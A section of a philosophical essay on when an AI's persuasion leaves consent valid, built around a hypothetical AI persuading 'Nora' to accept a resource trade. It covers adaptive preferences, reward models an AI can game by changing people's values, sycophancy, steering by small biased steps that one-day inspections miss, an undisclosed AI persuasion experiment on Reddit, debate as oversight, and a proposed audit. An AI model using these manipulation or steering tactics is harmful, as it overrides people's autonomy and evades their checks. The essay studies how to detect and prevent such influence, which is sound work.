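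In another case, a patient with an illness that will end her working life asks for an operation that might cure or kill her. All her life, novels, films, lessons and her parents have taught her that only productive lives have value. She came to believe this as a fact, and then to want a productive life for herself. Pettigrew suggests that her consent isn't completely effective either.

Pettigrew contrasts these cases with that of Holt, who has never wanted children but agrees to have one because society punishes childless people and Holt's partner keeps pressing. Raising the child leads Holt to see imaginative play, which once looked dull and repetitive, as a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have wanted a second child without the unjust pressure. Attention to the child changed Holt's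 mind. Pettigrew compares this with an example from the philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch, in which a woman who finds her daughter-in-law vulgar thinks about her more carefully and comes to see her as "refreshingly simple".

Pettigrew explains the difference by how much room and how many resources each mechanism leaves people to make up their own minds. The threat of punishment left the host little room to decide what to want. The patient had room but lacked resources such as other ways of thinking about work. Holt had both, and could have gone on finding the games dull even though injustice forced Holt to spend time with a child.

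The AI's year with Nora could have gone in any of these ways. It might have treated her coldly whenever she showed no interest in music, until loving music became safer for her. It might have chosen everything she read, picking only books that praised people who make things for strangers. Or it might have got her to join an orchestra, where she began to hear things in the music that she had missed. Her yes would sound the same in each case, but on Pettigrew's account, only joining the orchestra clearly leaves her able to give fully effective consent.

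### Applying the argument to an AI

Pettigrew deliberately limits his argument to pressure that is both social and unjust. Anyone applying it to an AI must therefore either show that the AI's persuasion was unjust or argue that the mechanisms he describes undermine consent even without injustice.

Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, also relies on injustice, holding that a preference isn't autonomous if injustice played the right kind of part in causing it. An AI that hints at taking away Nora's house would plainly treat her unjustly. A kindly AI that fills her shelves with one-sided books is harder to judge, and Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, shows why. He imagines a society that offers women caring roles and rewards men for pursuing their own interests. Both come to want the roles they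 are offered, and the society then satisfies those preferences. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences count, but on Enoch's account, whether they count depends on whether the society is oppressive. An AI that gives people a love of music and then supplies the music raises the same problem. To avoid this circularity, a judge needs a complaint that doesn't depend on the new preferences, such as a breach of the duty to give Nora an honest account of a proposal about her own resources.

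A preference caused by injustice isn't always nonautonomous. Pettigrew describes a gay man who prizes self-sufficiency but joins an activist group because he can't overcome his society's homophobia alone. He resents the meetings at first, then comes to value working with others more than he would value winning by himself. Oppression caused that preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices nonautonomous.

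The alternative is to drop the requirement of injustice. If every book on Nora's shelves supports the same view, she lacks other ways of thinking, whether or not the person who chose them meant well. But parents and teachers also limit what children hear, and a rule without that requirement might condemn nearly every upbringing. One could apply the rule only when a persuader aims at a particular result and the person being persuaded is an adult with values of her own. It would then cover the AI but not most parents.

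*Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) offers an objection that doesn't mention injustice: the preference results from covert influence, meaning that its explanation is one the person who has it is necessarily unaware of. People can't have decided for themselves on a preference formed this way. The objection would apply to an AI whose methods work only while Nora doesn't notice them, but not to one that explained its plan to her and then carried it out. The host with the ornament might also know what the family had done, in which case the objection wouldn't apply there either.

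Attention also needs scrutiny when an AI arranges it. Nora can't attend to distant civilizations as Holt attended to a child, because she has only the AI's descriptions of them. She can listen to the music her own community would make, but coming to love that music isn't the same as caring whether strangers get what they love. The AI may also have compared thousands of pieces and picked the ones sure to win her over. In that case she really did listen, but there was little chance that she would be bored. Her new preference supports consent in the way Holt's does only if the experience could have failed to move her.

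### Approval that every persuasion produces

The AI might answer that this history doesn't matter because Nora is happy with what happened. Suppose the trade is worth −1 to her by her present values. Persuasion A would lead her to value it at +5. Persuasion B, equally honest and equally long, would teach her to love her community's independence. She would then assign +5 to the opposite deal, which locks the same 5% of the resources in a fund that nobody may ever spend on outsiders. Refusing both deals is worth 0. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

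| Nora's values | The trade | The opposite deal | What she thinks of her history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | −1 | −1 | Glad that nobody changed her |
| After persuasion A | +5 | −5 | Glad of persuasion A |
| After persuasion B | −5 | +5 | Glad of persuasion B |

After persuasion A, Nora thinks she nearly missed something worth 5, and thanks the AI. After persuasion B, she thanks it just as warmly, and shudders at the thought that it might have taught her to care about strangers' music. If the AI promises beforehand that she will be glad, the promise will come true whichever persuasion it picks, so the promise gives her no reason to prefer either one or to agree to be persuaded at all. Her approval afterwards doesn't help a judge either, because if she was certain to approve in both cases, her approval doesn't change the odds that the AI chose well.

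The AI can't solve this problem by measuring how strongly she approves. If persuasion B produced a value of +6, that would show only that it was more effective, and a rule that favoured stronger feelings would reward persuaders for producing fanatics. Asking whether she approves of being a person with these values doesn't help either. Pettigrew describes a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women, then to prefer being someone with that preference, and so on. His approval at each level may come from the same community pressure.

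Regret would be more informative. If the AI worked for a year to make Nora glad of the trade and she still wishes it hadn't, something has probably gone wrong. Her approval today doesn't give the AI permission for what it did to her last year, but her new values can matter for future decisions. If she acquired them in a way that left her free to make up her own mind, she can consent to the next trade, as Holt can consent to a second child.

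### Patients who later agreed that they needed hospital

Psychiatry has evidence about later endorsement by real people, because hospitals sometimes admit patients against their will in the belief that they will come to approve. The psychiatrist Alan Stone called this belief the "thank you" theory. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner et al., 1999) reports interviews with 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and with about 270 of them again roughly a month after discharge. Of the 64 who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had thought they needed it changed their minds.

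The patients reported as much coercion as before, thought the process no fairer, and felt no better about the admission. They probably hadn't just cheered up, since a better mood should have softened these judgements too. Gardner and colleagues conclude that patients who felt coerced weren't grateful, even when they now thought that they had needed treatment. Coercion also seemed to make a change of mind less likely. Of the patients who had denied needing hospital, 44% of those who felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 72% of those who didn't. Among the involuntary patients who had denied it, 61% still denied it.

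Other research has found more approval. *Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010) cites a review in which between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. It also cites a study in which 83% of patients who regained the ability to make treatment decisions approved in retrospect, even where doctors had overridden their wishes. Those patients are a poor parallel for Nora, who was able to decide when she refused. In *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a review of 26 qualitative studies, patients described being in hospital either as care and protection or as a violation of their rights.

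Gardner and colleagues quote the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who argues that if enough patients approve afterwards, doctors may have been right not to give the earlier refusal too much weight. But the later approval doesn't remove the force of that refusal. Similarly, a judge should ask Nora separately whether she is glad she made the trade and whether she is glad of how the AI got her to accept it, since many patients would be glad they were treated but not of how it came about.

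Two features of the hospital study limit what an AI could conclude from it. All the patients went into hospital, so nobody knows how many similar people who stayed at home were equally glad they had. Also, nearly half of the patients who had denied needing hospital never changed their minds, so the approval of those who did is more informative than approval would be if an AI could get it from everyone.

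### A formal model of changing values

An AI's designers also have to decide which of Nora's values it should try to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice with an extension of the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. In the standard model, the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a single fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. A dynamic reward Markov decision process consists of:

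- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *Θ*, the possible cognitive states of the person
- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world and the person change to *s*′ and *θ*′ after action *a*
- *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that the person would give the step when in cognitive state *θ*

The AI's actions can now change the values a person uses to judge them. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Nora's situation is ambiguous in this sense because her present values favour doing nothing, while persuasions A and B would give her values that favour opposite deals.

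Suppose the AI plans for ten years. In the first year it begins the trade and carries out persuasion A, so Nora still has her old values that year and the new ones for the other nine. The trade is worth −1 or +5 each year, depending on her values, and doing nothing scores 0. The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Objective | Whose values judge each year | Score for persuasion A and the trade | Main weakness |
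|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Nora's in that year | −1 + 9 × 5 = 44 | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Nora's at the end | 10 × 5 = 50 | Ignores everything she thought earlier |
| Initial reward | Nora's at the start | 10 × (−1) = −10 | Locks in her first values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | −10, if they would have stayed the same | Gives up on helping her values improve |
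| Constrained real-time reward | Nora's in that year, but the AI may not alter how her values develop | None, as the rule forbids it | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | Nora's now, looking one year ahead | −1 | Allows influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One chosen set | 50, −10 or −50, depending on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could reach | None, as the rule forbids it | Often permits only inaction |

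The objectives that reward persuasion do so regardless of its direction. Persuasion B and the opposite deal would also score 44 in real time and 50 at the end, so a trivial difference in cost could determine what Nora ends up loving. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so an AI that maximizes real-time reward over three or more steps will convert him.

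Training a machine to maximize final reward amounts to making later endorsement its goal. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models from human feedback is similar, because people judge an answer after reading it. Without precautions, such training can reward a model for flattering its judges or hiding information from them. The researchers suggest this may help explain why models flatter people.

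Relying on Nora's initial values could trap her, even though it seems safer. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that serves his initial values will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. The objective can also change people's values. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. Natural shifts reward has the same defect in Derek's case.

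How far ahead the AI plans also matters. Under real-time reward, the AI gains from persuading Nora if it plans at least two years ahead, since −1 + 5 is more than 0. Even if she hated the trade so much that its first year scored −100, an AI that planned over 22 years would still persuade her, because 21 good years are worth 105. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, for people who can change only once and irreversibly, a long enough plan will always include the change if the average reward after it is higher than the best average without it. But short plans are also risky, because a recommender system that looks only one step ahead will show clickbait, whereas one that looks further will take into account that users lose trust in it.

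ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is the most cautious objective. It considers only policies that score at least as well as doing nothing under every reachable set of values, and picks one that can't be improved under one set without doing worse under another. An AI following this rule could mend Nora's roof, provided that no version of her would object. But it couldn't help her change in any way that even one of her possible selves would rate as worse than doing nothing. This would block much welcome change. The woman who finds the trade creepy, and wishes she didn't, might ask the AI to help her get over it. If that led her to accept the trade, the result might score worse than doing nothing under her present values, and the rule would forbid the help she had asked for. The difficulty is partly that the model, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, has no direct way to express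 people's wishes about how their own values should change.

The model also leaves out how a change came about. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers fit a different story about Bob, in which the influence seems desirable. Pettigrew's account suggests that the numbers omit the cause of the change, since a record of Holt's values before and after wouldn't show whether attention or fear had changed them. Comparison with inaction is also a problem, because it is unclear what inaction would mean for an AI that already runs the community's affairs. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to choose between caution that may rule out most help and difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without such a theory.

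### Idealization procedures that approve of themselves

Carroll and colleagues class coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged reward because it judges everything by the values of the extrapolated self. If Nora's extrapolated self has the values that persuasion A would give her, the AI can claim that it is only giving her values she would have reached anyway. But whether her extrapolated self has those values depends on the idealization procedure. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay is the source of Alfred and his robot puppy, argues that there may be no privileged way to choose one.

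One could try to pick the procedure without consulting the person, for example by giving everyone full information. Carlsmith doubts that this leads to a single result. The order in which people read a certain book and have a certain experience may affect the values they end up with, even if they all eventually learn everything. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who knows this could see the novel as brainwashing, but she would see it as a revelation after reading it. Full information doesn't settle whether her idealized self should have read it. It also can't settle how she should weigh conflicting values, if facts alone never determine what people should want.

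One could instead use the procedure the person prefers now. But people are often torn about how to resolve their conflicts, and some would choose badly. A man might want to settle his beliefs early and never hear another argument. If his present preference determines which procedure is right, he cannot have chosen the wrong one.

Replying that he wouldn't want that procedure if he were wiser is circular, because it defines the right procedure as the one he would choose after idealization, and he needs a procedure to get there. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. A procedure can also easily lead people to approve of it. Someone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Persuasions A and B raised the same problem, but now it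 affects the standard by which the AI hoped to choose between them.

Carlsmith considers two possibilities that would make this problem less serious. Most reasonable procedures may lead to similar values in the end, or they may lead to different values that still agree on a good deal. For example, hardly any version of a person would want to spend everything on eating bricks. An AI could use such agreement to rule out terrible deals, but the agreement is less likely to help with an acausal trade, since informed people already disagree about that. Carlsmith concludes that people can consult their idealized selves as advisers but must still choose which of them to listen to, and that such choices partly create a person's values. If so, a persuader that makes those choices for Nora isn't discovering her true values.

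### Small steps

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay proposes a way to avoid this circularity. The commenter appears to be the AI researcher Paul Christiano, because the comment mentions its writer's own earlier sketch of an idealized civilization, which a reply dates to 2012. That matches *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), which tries to specify a goal for an AI through a process of this general kind. The commenter agrees that people shouldn't trust just any procedure that approves of itself, and suggests "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". People first make a change they already trust, such as removing the risk of some catastrophe. The slightly wiser people who result then decide on the next change.

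This is better than later endorsement because people approve each change before it happens, using values they already have. Present Nora would probably refuse a year of persuasion designed to give her a new love, but she might happily agree to go to one concert. Carlsmith replied that this approach seemed a reasonable kind of idealization to defer to. According to the comment itself, though, the simple version loses its value once people have fixed the most obvious and urgent problems, and every choice along the way depends on values.

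The proposal is also more vulnerable when a persuader suggests the steps. Suppose each step raises the value Nora puts on one of the deals by one point, and she will agree to any step of that size. Six steps towards the trade take its value from −1 to +5, and six steps the other way do the same for the opposite deal. If coin flips set the direction of each step, the chance that all six would go towards the trade would be 1 in 64. An AI that chose every step could make all six go that way every time, and Nora would have approved each step in advance.

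Subtler steering would also work, given time. Suppose the AI talks to Nora every day, and each conversation has a 55% chance of moving her slightly towards the trade and a 45% chance of moving her slightly away from it. If the moves are independent and of equal size, the chance that she is closer to the trade after 1,000 days is about 99.9%. Someone who looked at one day's conversation would almost certainly miss the bias. The AI could create this bias by proposing concerts slightly more often than evenings about local history, or by describing concerts a little more warmly. It could also stop proposing steps once she was ready to say yes, so that her values settled where they best suited the deal.

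One person's steps can change who approves the steps of others. The comment warns that early steps in a group can fundamentally alter the balance of power. If the AI begins with the teachers among the 1,000 people, their pupils may later need little persuading.

One safeguard would be to show Nora where the steps are likely to lead and let her veto the destination as well. This would expose an AI that was secretly working towards +5. But the Americans of 1800 would have vetoed much of the America of 2000, and Holt would have vetoed becoming someone who wanted a second child. Nora could instead agree to a series of steps without knowing where it will end, as students do when they start university. She takes a much greater risk than they do if the AI has already decided what she will value when she finishes.

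## Designing and auditing a consent process

A university student can choose her course, hear teachers who disagree, and drop out. Nora could have similar protections if the AI followed a fixed procedure that other people could check. The procedure has seven steps, and each guards against a different failure.

### Seven steps

The AI should begin by asking Nora whether she wants to hear its case for the trade. This stops it from intruding on someone who has already answered, and from treating its own forecast as an invitation to persuade her. The AI should name the subject and set a limit, such as an hour a week for two months. It should ask about facts and values separately, because Nora might be happy to learn some decision theory but not want the AI to try to change what she loves. If she says no, the AI can leave its material in the library in case she ever wants it.

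If Nora says yes, the AI should tell her what it is aiming at and how it expects her to respond. Otherwise, as with the gardener story, she could know that the AI wants to move her but not how it chose what to tell her. It might say, "I want you to accept, and I think there's an 80% chance that you will after this course. If I argued the other side as hard, I think there's a 75% chance that you would refuse." Nora would learn that her answer depends heavily on who teaches her, and she might ask for another teacher. The forecast could influence her, so the AI could leave it with someone else and let her decide when to read it. Costello and colleagues' experiments suggest that a warning alone may not make her much harder to persuade, but it would give her a chance to walk away and let other people check the AI's prediction.

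Next, the AI should present the strongest case on both sides, so that she doesn't decide without hearing an important objection. The AI is a poor choice to write the case against, since it thinks that case is mistaken. Causal decision theorists should write it or at least approve it. One test of the AI's version would be to mix it with versions by people who hold the view and see whether other causal decision theorists can pick it out.

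Nora also needs an independent adviser, because she may not be able to find a flaw in an argument herself. She should choose the adviser, and the fee shouldn't depend on her answer. The adviser should see the AI's rejected drafts as well as the ones it used, and should read transcripts instead of talking to the AI, which might persuade the adviser too. A second AI could do the job, but two systems trained on similar texts may make similar mistakes. If the first AI's own checks and the adviser each miss 30% of serious flaws, 9% get past both when the misses are independent, but 30% do when both miss the same flaws.

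Then she should wait, perhaps for six months, and the AI shouldn't mention the trade during that time. The delay guards against a yes prompted by a mood or by the immediate effect of a conversation. It may also give her time to change in ways that a course can't speed up. Stefan Torges writes in *How long is the long reflection?*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

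She should also be able to withdraw after accepting, in case she discovers a mistake later. To allow this, the community could commit half a percent of its resources a year for ten years instead of 5% at once. Distant people who reason similarly would presumably keep a right to withdraw as well. If both sides withdraw about equally often, what the community gives up and what it expects to gain shrink in the same proportion, so the trade is still worth making when *p* − *q* is greater than one third.

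Finally, if Nora refuses after all this, the AI should treat her answer as final. Some people who would have accepted after another conversation won't be asked again, but without this rule the AI could disregard every refusal and keep coming back until the person was tired or missed a flaw in its argument. Nora may reopen the subject whenever she likes, and the AI must still correct anything false that it told her. Someone other than the AI has to judge whether she has thought her refusal through, because a persuader can always find one more point that a refuser hasn't grasped. The adviser could ask her to explain each side's case in her own words, and should ask the same of people who accept.

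### Whether permission can be manufactured

An AI that can predict Nora's reactions could also choose when and how to ask for her permission so that she gives it. It might ask her just after a walk in the woods and describe the course as a chance to help forests. Suppose a request like that gets permission from 950 of 1,000 people, and the course then persuades 90% of them, so 855 accept. If a plain request gets permission from only 400 of the 1,000 and the course works equally well on them, 360 accept. More than half of the AI's 855 acceptances would then be due to the way it asked, and someone who inspected only the course would miss this.

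Small permissions can also lead to larger ones. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (Freedman and Fraser, 1966), researchers asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. When this was the first request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had been asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Later studies have usually found much smaller effects, but an AI could still try to lead Nora from a five-minute chat to an hour, and from an hour to a course.

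It is better to make the first request for permission so plain that it can't do much persuading than to require permission to ask, which would only raise the same problem one step earlier. People rather than the AI could write one short form, send it to everyone on the same day, and count silence as a no. They could also test several wordings on random groups. If the share of people who give permission ranges from 40% to 95% depending on the wording, the wording is producing much of the agreement.

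Nora's permission could also be too broad. If she tells the AI to persuade her of anything her wiser self would accept, the AI's forecasts determine what she has agreed to. Her permission has to rest on what she knew when she gave it. She would probably be glad afterwards, but a skilled persuader could make her glad of almost anything.

### The experiment on Change My View

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-powered accounts argue with people there without telling them.

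*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes a system that assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For the first kind, the AI saw only the post. For the second, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model the researchers had trained on replies that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, had an AI judge them in a knockout tournament, and published the winner. This was a small version of what Nora's AI did when it compared thousands of stories.

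The AI replies won deltas 17% of the time without personal details, 18% with them, and 9% when they imitated the forum's successful replies. Human replies won deltas 3% of the time. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because each AI reply was picked from 16 drafts, while the human figure includes careless replies. The researchers also left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

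Some of the accounts used invented identities. The moderators listed accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). iAfrica reports that the instructions to the AI falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

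The researchers replied that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, that one of them had reviewed every comment for harmful content, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Earlier experiments had mostly used paid participants who knew they were being observed and might have reacted differently because of it. This is a good reason to study people in ordinary conditions, but the researchers could have preserved much of that realism by asking the forum's members beforehand whether they would accept some AI replies at an unannounced time.

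People who posted on the forum had in a sense agreed to be persuaded, which makes the case more complicated than persuading someone who never asked. However, the forum's rules banned bots and undisclosed AI, so members had invited other people to argue with them. The invented lives made this worse, because when someone says he has survived rape, his experience is part of the reason he is offering, and here nobody had lived through it. A delta shows that the argument moved the person who awarded it, but not that they agreed to how the researchers produced it. The lack of complaints doesn't show consent either, because nobody on the forum seems to have suspected that the commenters were AI. A request for permission should therefore state who will do the persuading and by what means.

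### Debate between AI advocates

A community that wants both sides of an argument could have two AI systems debate each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers, each tries to expose the other's errors, and a less capable judge decides. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one.

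*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea strong early support. In its experiment, two AI debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges hadn't read the story, but a tool showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, whereas the fear with a single capable persuader is that more skill makes agreement less informative.

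The benefit of debate depended partly on the type of question. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, had weaker models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks. Debate worked better than a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge hadn't seen, but on other tasks the results of that comparison were mixed.

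Later work tested people with strong prior views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about Covid-19, and found that those who heard a debate were about 10% more accurate than those who heard one adviser. The improvement was much larger among people with mainstream beliefs about the disease than among sceptics. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that, on questions of opinion, the second speaker had a significant advantage when debaters took turns, and models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to like. A debate for Nora should therefore assign the sides and have both advocates submit their arguments at the same time.

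Supervision is still difficult when the system is much more capable than its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They estimated that debate would succeed about 52% of the time when the stronger system was 400 points ahead in general ability, on a scale like chess ratings. A chess player with that lead would expect to win about ten games for every one lost. Debate succeeded less often when the gap was wider.

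An honest advocate may also be unable to find the other side's mistake. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. Suppose an estimate of *p* − *q* depends on 100 assumptions, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them are right is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰), but an advocate who attacks any particular one will be wrong 99 times out of 100 and look foolish to the judge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a format in which one side breaks the argument into parts and the other assigns probabilities to them. They proved that an honest debater can then win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. A trade that is barely worth making might not meet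 that condition.

Debate seems likely to help Nora more with the decision theory than with the distant civilizations. She can check what both advocates quote from the same philosophers, but no text settles how many similar reasoners exist. The advocates may also share a false assumption, which neither would then point out. If Nora understands the facts and is still unsure how much she cares about strangers' music, there may be no right answer for debate to find, though it can still show her what each choice would mean for things she already values.

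### Existing rules on AI influence

AI companies already publish rules for how their models may influence people. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models. It allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are "accurate and relevant". This standard would rule out the gardener story but permit an honest description of a forest. The document also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, so Claude couldn't teach a course on the trade while hiding causal decision theory.

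Askell and colleagues add that Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable telling them how it is influencing them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. They also want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that small nudges could affect a whole society. They accept that people may rely on an AI they can't check, as they do on a good doctor, but only if people's trust changes with how reliable the AI is. That condition is hard to meet for advice about acausal trade, because nobody ever learns how earlier advice turned out.

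OpenAI's rules have changed more over time. Its first Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*. That would have discouraged even an honest course on the trade unless Nora had asked for one. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version that told models to avoid steering users with an agenda. The October 2026 revision makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

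One passage in the revision, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, deals almost exactly with the gap between actual people and their extrapolated selves. The model should consider how a user might respond to new information or more time to think, and may help the user reflect. But it must not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This is close to the middle position, under which the AI may raise the trade again on the basis of a forecast but may not make it.

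The revision also deals with people who try to bind themselves. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. ChatGPT should check once, then order the cake if the user confirms. By the same reasoning, if Nora said she never wanted to discuss the trade again and later asked about it, the AI could check and then answer. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. That would help Nora if she expected the AI to keep hinting at forests until she brought up the trade herself.

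Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. Because the effect is enough, the ban could cover a system that has no intentions. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

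The law requires harm, which makes it hard to apply to an acausal trade. A regulator could point to the 5% of resources that the community gave up. The AI's developer could answer that the community received a larger expected benefit in return, and no later event would show who was right. The table gives a rough reading of how each set of rules applies to the running case.

| What the AI does | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec | Article 5 |
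|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the deal although people have refused | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably not covered, since nobody's decision has changed |
| Tells Nora the gardener story | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Forbidden only if significant harm is likely |
| Hides causal decision theory | Forbidden | Forbidden by default | Forbidden only if it counts as deceptive and significant harm is likely |
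| Argues again after a considered refusal | Discouraged | Left mostly to judgement | Allowed if the arguments are honest |

Anthropic's rules let a business that uses Claude turn off balanced perspectives for purposes such as debate practice. OpenAI lets users and developers explicitly ask for a particular point of view, although the model shouldn't guess that they want one. OpenAI also commits, as one of its red lines, not to let its models be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, at least on a targeted or large scale. Anthropic's usage policy bans fake accounts in deceptive campaigns. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the policy also requires qualified human oversight when AI is used for decisions that affect people's finances. None of these rules clearly requires an AI to ask permission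 before trying to persuade someone, or to stop for good after a considered refusal.

Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) built HumanAgencyBench, a test in which language models write realistic requests and score how well an AI assistant's answers support the user's agency. Support was low to moderate overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values. A community therefore can't tell from a developer's published rules how the developer's AI will behave, and has to measure the AI's influence directly.

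### An audit with four groups

Suppose auditors randomly divide the 1,000 people into four groups of 250. One group gets neutral information about the trade, one hears the AI argue for it, one hears the AI argue against it, and one hears both sides. The auditors then ask everyone whether they would accept the trade. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| What the group hears | Accept in the first audit | Accept in the second audit |
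|---|---|---|
| Neutral information | 35% | 75% |
| Argument for | 85% | 85% |
| Argument against | 10% | 70% |
| Both sides | 45% | 78% |

Because the groups are random, each shows roughly what all 1,000 people would have done after hearing the same case. In the first audit, 85% would accept after hearing the case for the trade, but only 10% would after hearing the case against it. At most 10% would therefore accept either way, and at least 75% would change their answer depending on which case the AI made, so the AI largely determines the answer. In the second audit, 85% would accept after hearing the case for the trade and only 30% would refuse after hearing the case against it, so at least 55% would accept either way. The AI still has some influence, but most people's answers don't depend on which case it makes.

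The figures have some sampling error. For a group of 250 with an acceptance rate near 45%, the margin is about 6 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 250) ≈ 0.062

Differences between groups are less certain. In the first audit, the 10-point difference between the group given neutral information and the group that heard both sides has a margin of error of about 8.5 points, so hearing both sides may have made very little difference. The 3-point difference between the same groups in the second audit could easily be due to chance. But the 75-point difference between the two one-sided groups in the first audit has a margin of error of about 6 points, so sampling error can't plausibly explain it.

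A large difference between one-sided groups doesn't by itself show that a fair process would fail. Jurors who heard only the prosecution would convict more often than jurors who heard only the defence, which is a good reason to let them hear both. For Nora, it matters more whether the AI can still steer people who hear both sides. The auditors could test this by dividing the last group in two and giving the AI a different goal in each half. If 46% accept when its goal is acceptance and 44% accept when its goal is refusal, the format is probably limiting its influence. If 70% and 25% accept, the AI is steering people through the order, wording or quality of the arguments.

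The audit would miss any bias that all four groups share. If every group got the same inflated estimate of *p* − *q*, acceptance could be high in all of them. The second set of results would also look the same if the AI had spent ten years teaching everyone to love strangers' music, or if everyone feared losing their homes. Auditors could look for such causes by having outsiders write the neutral information and by adding a group from a community that the AI doesn't manage. They would still miss mistakes that both communities make.

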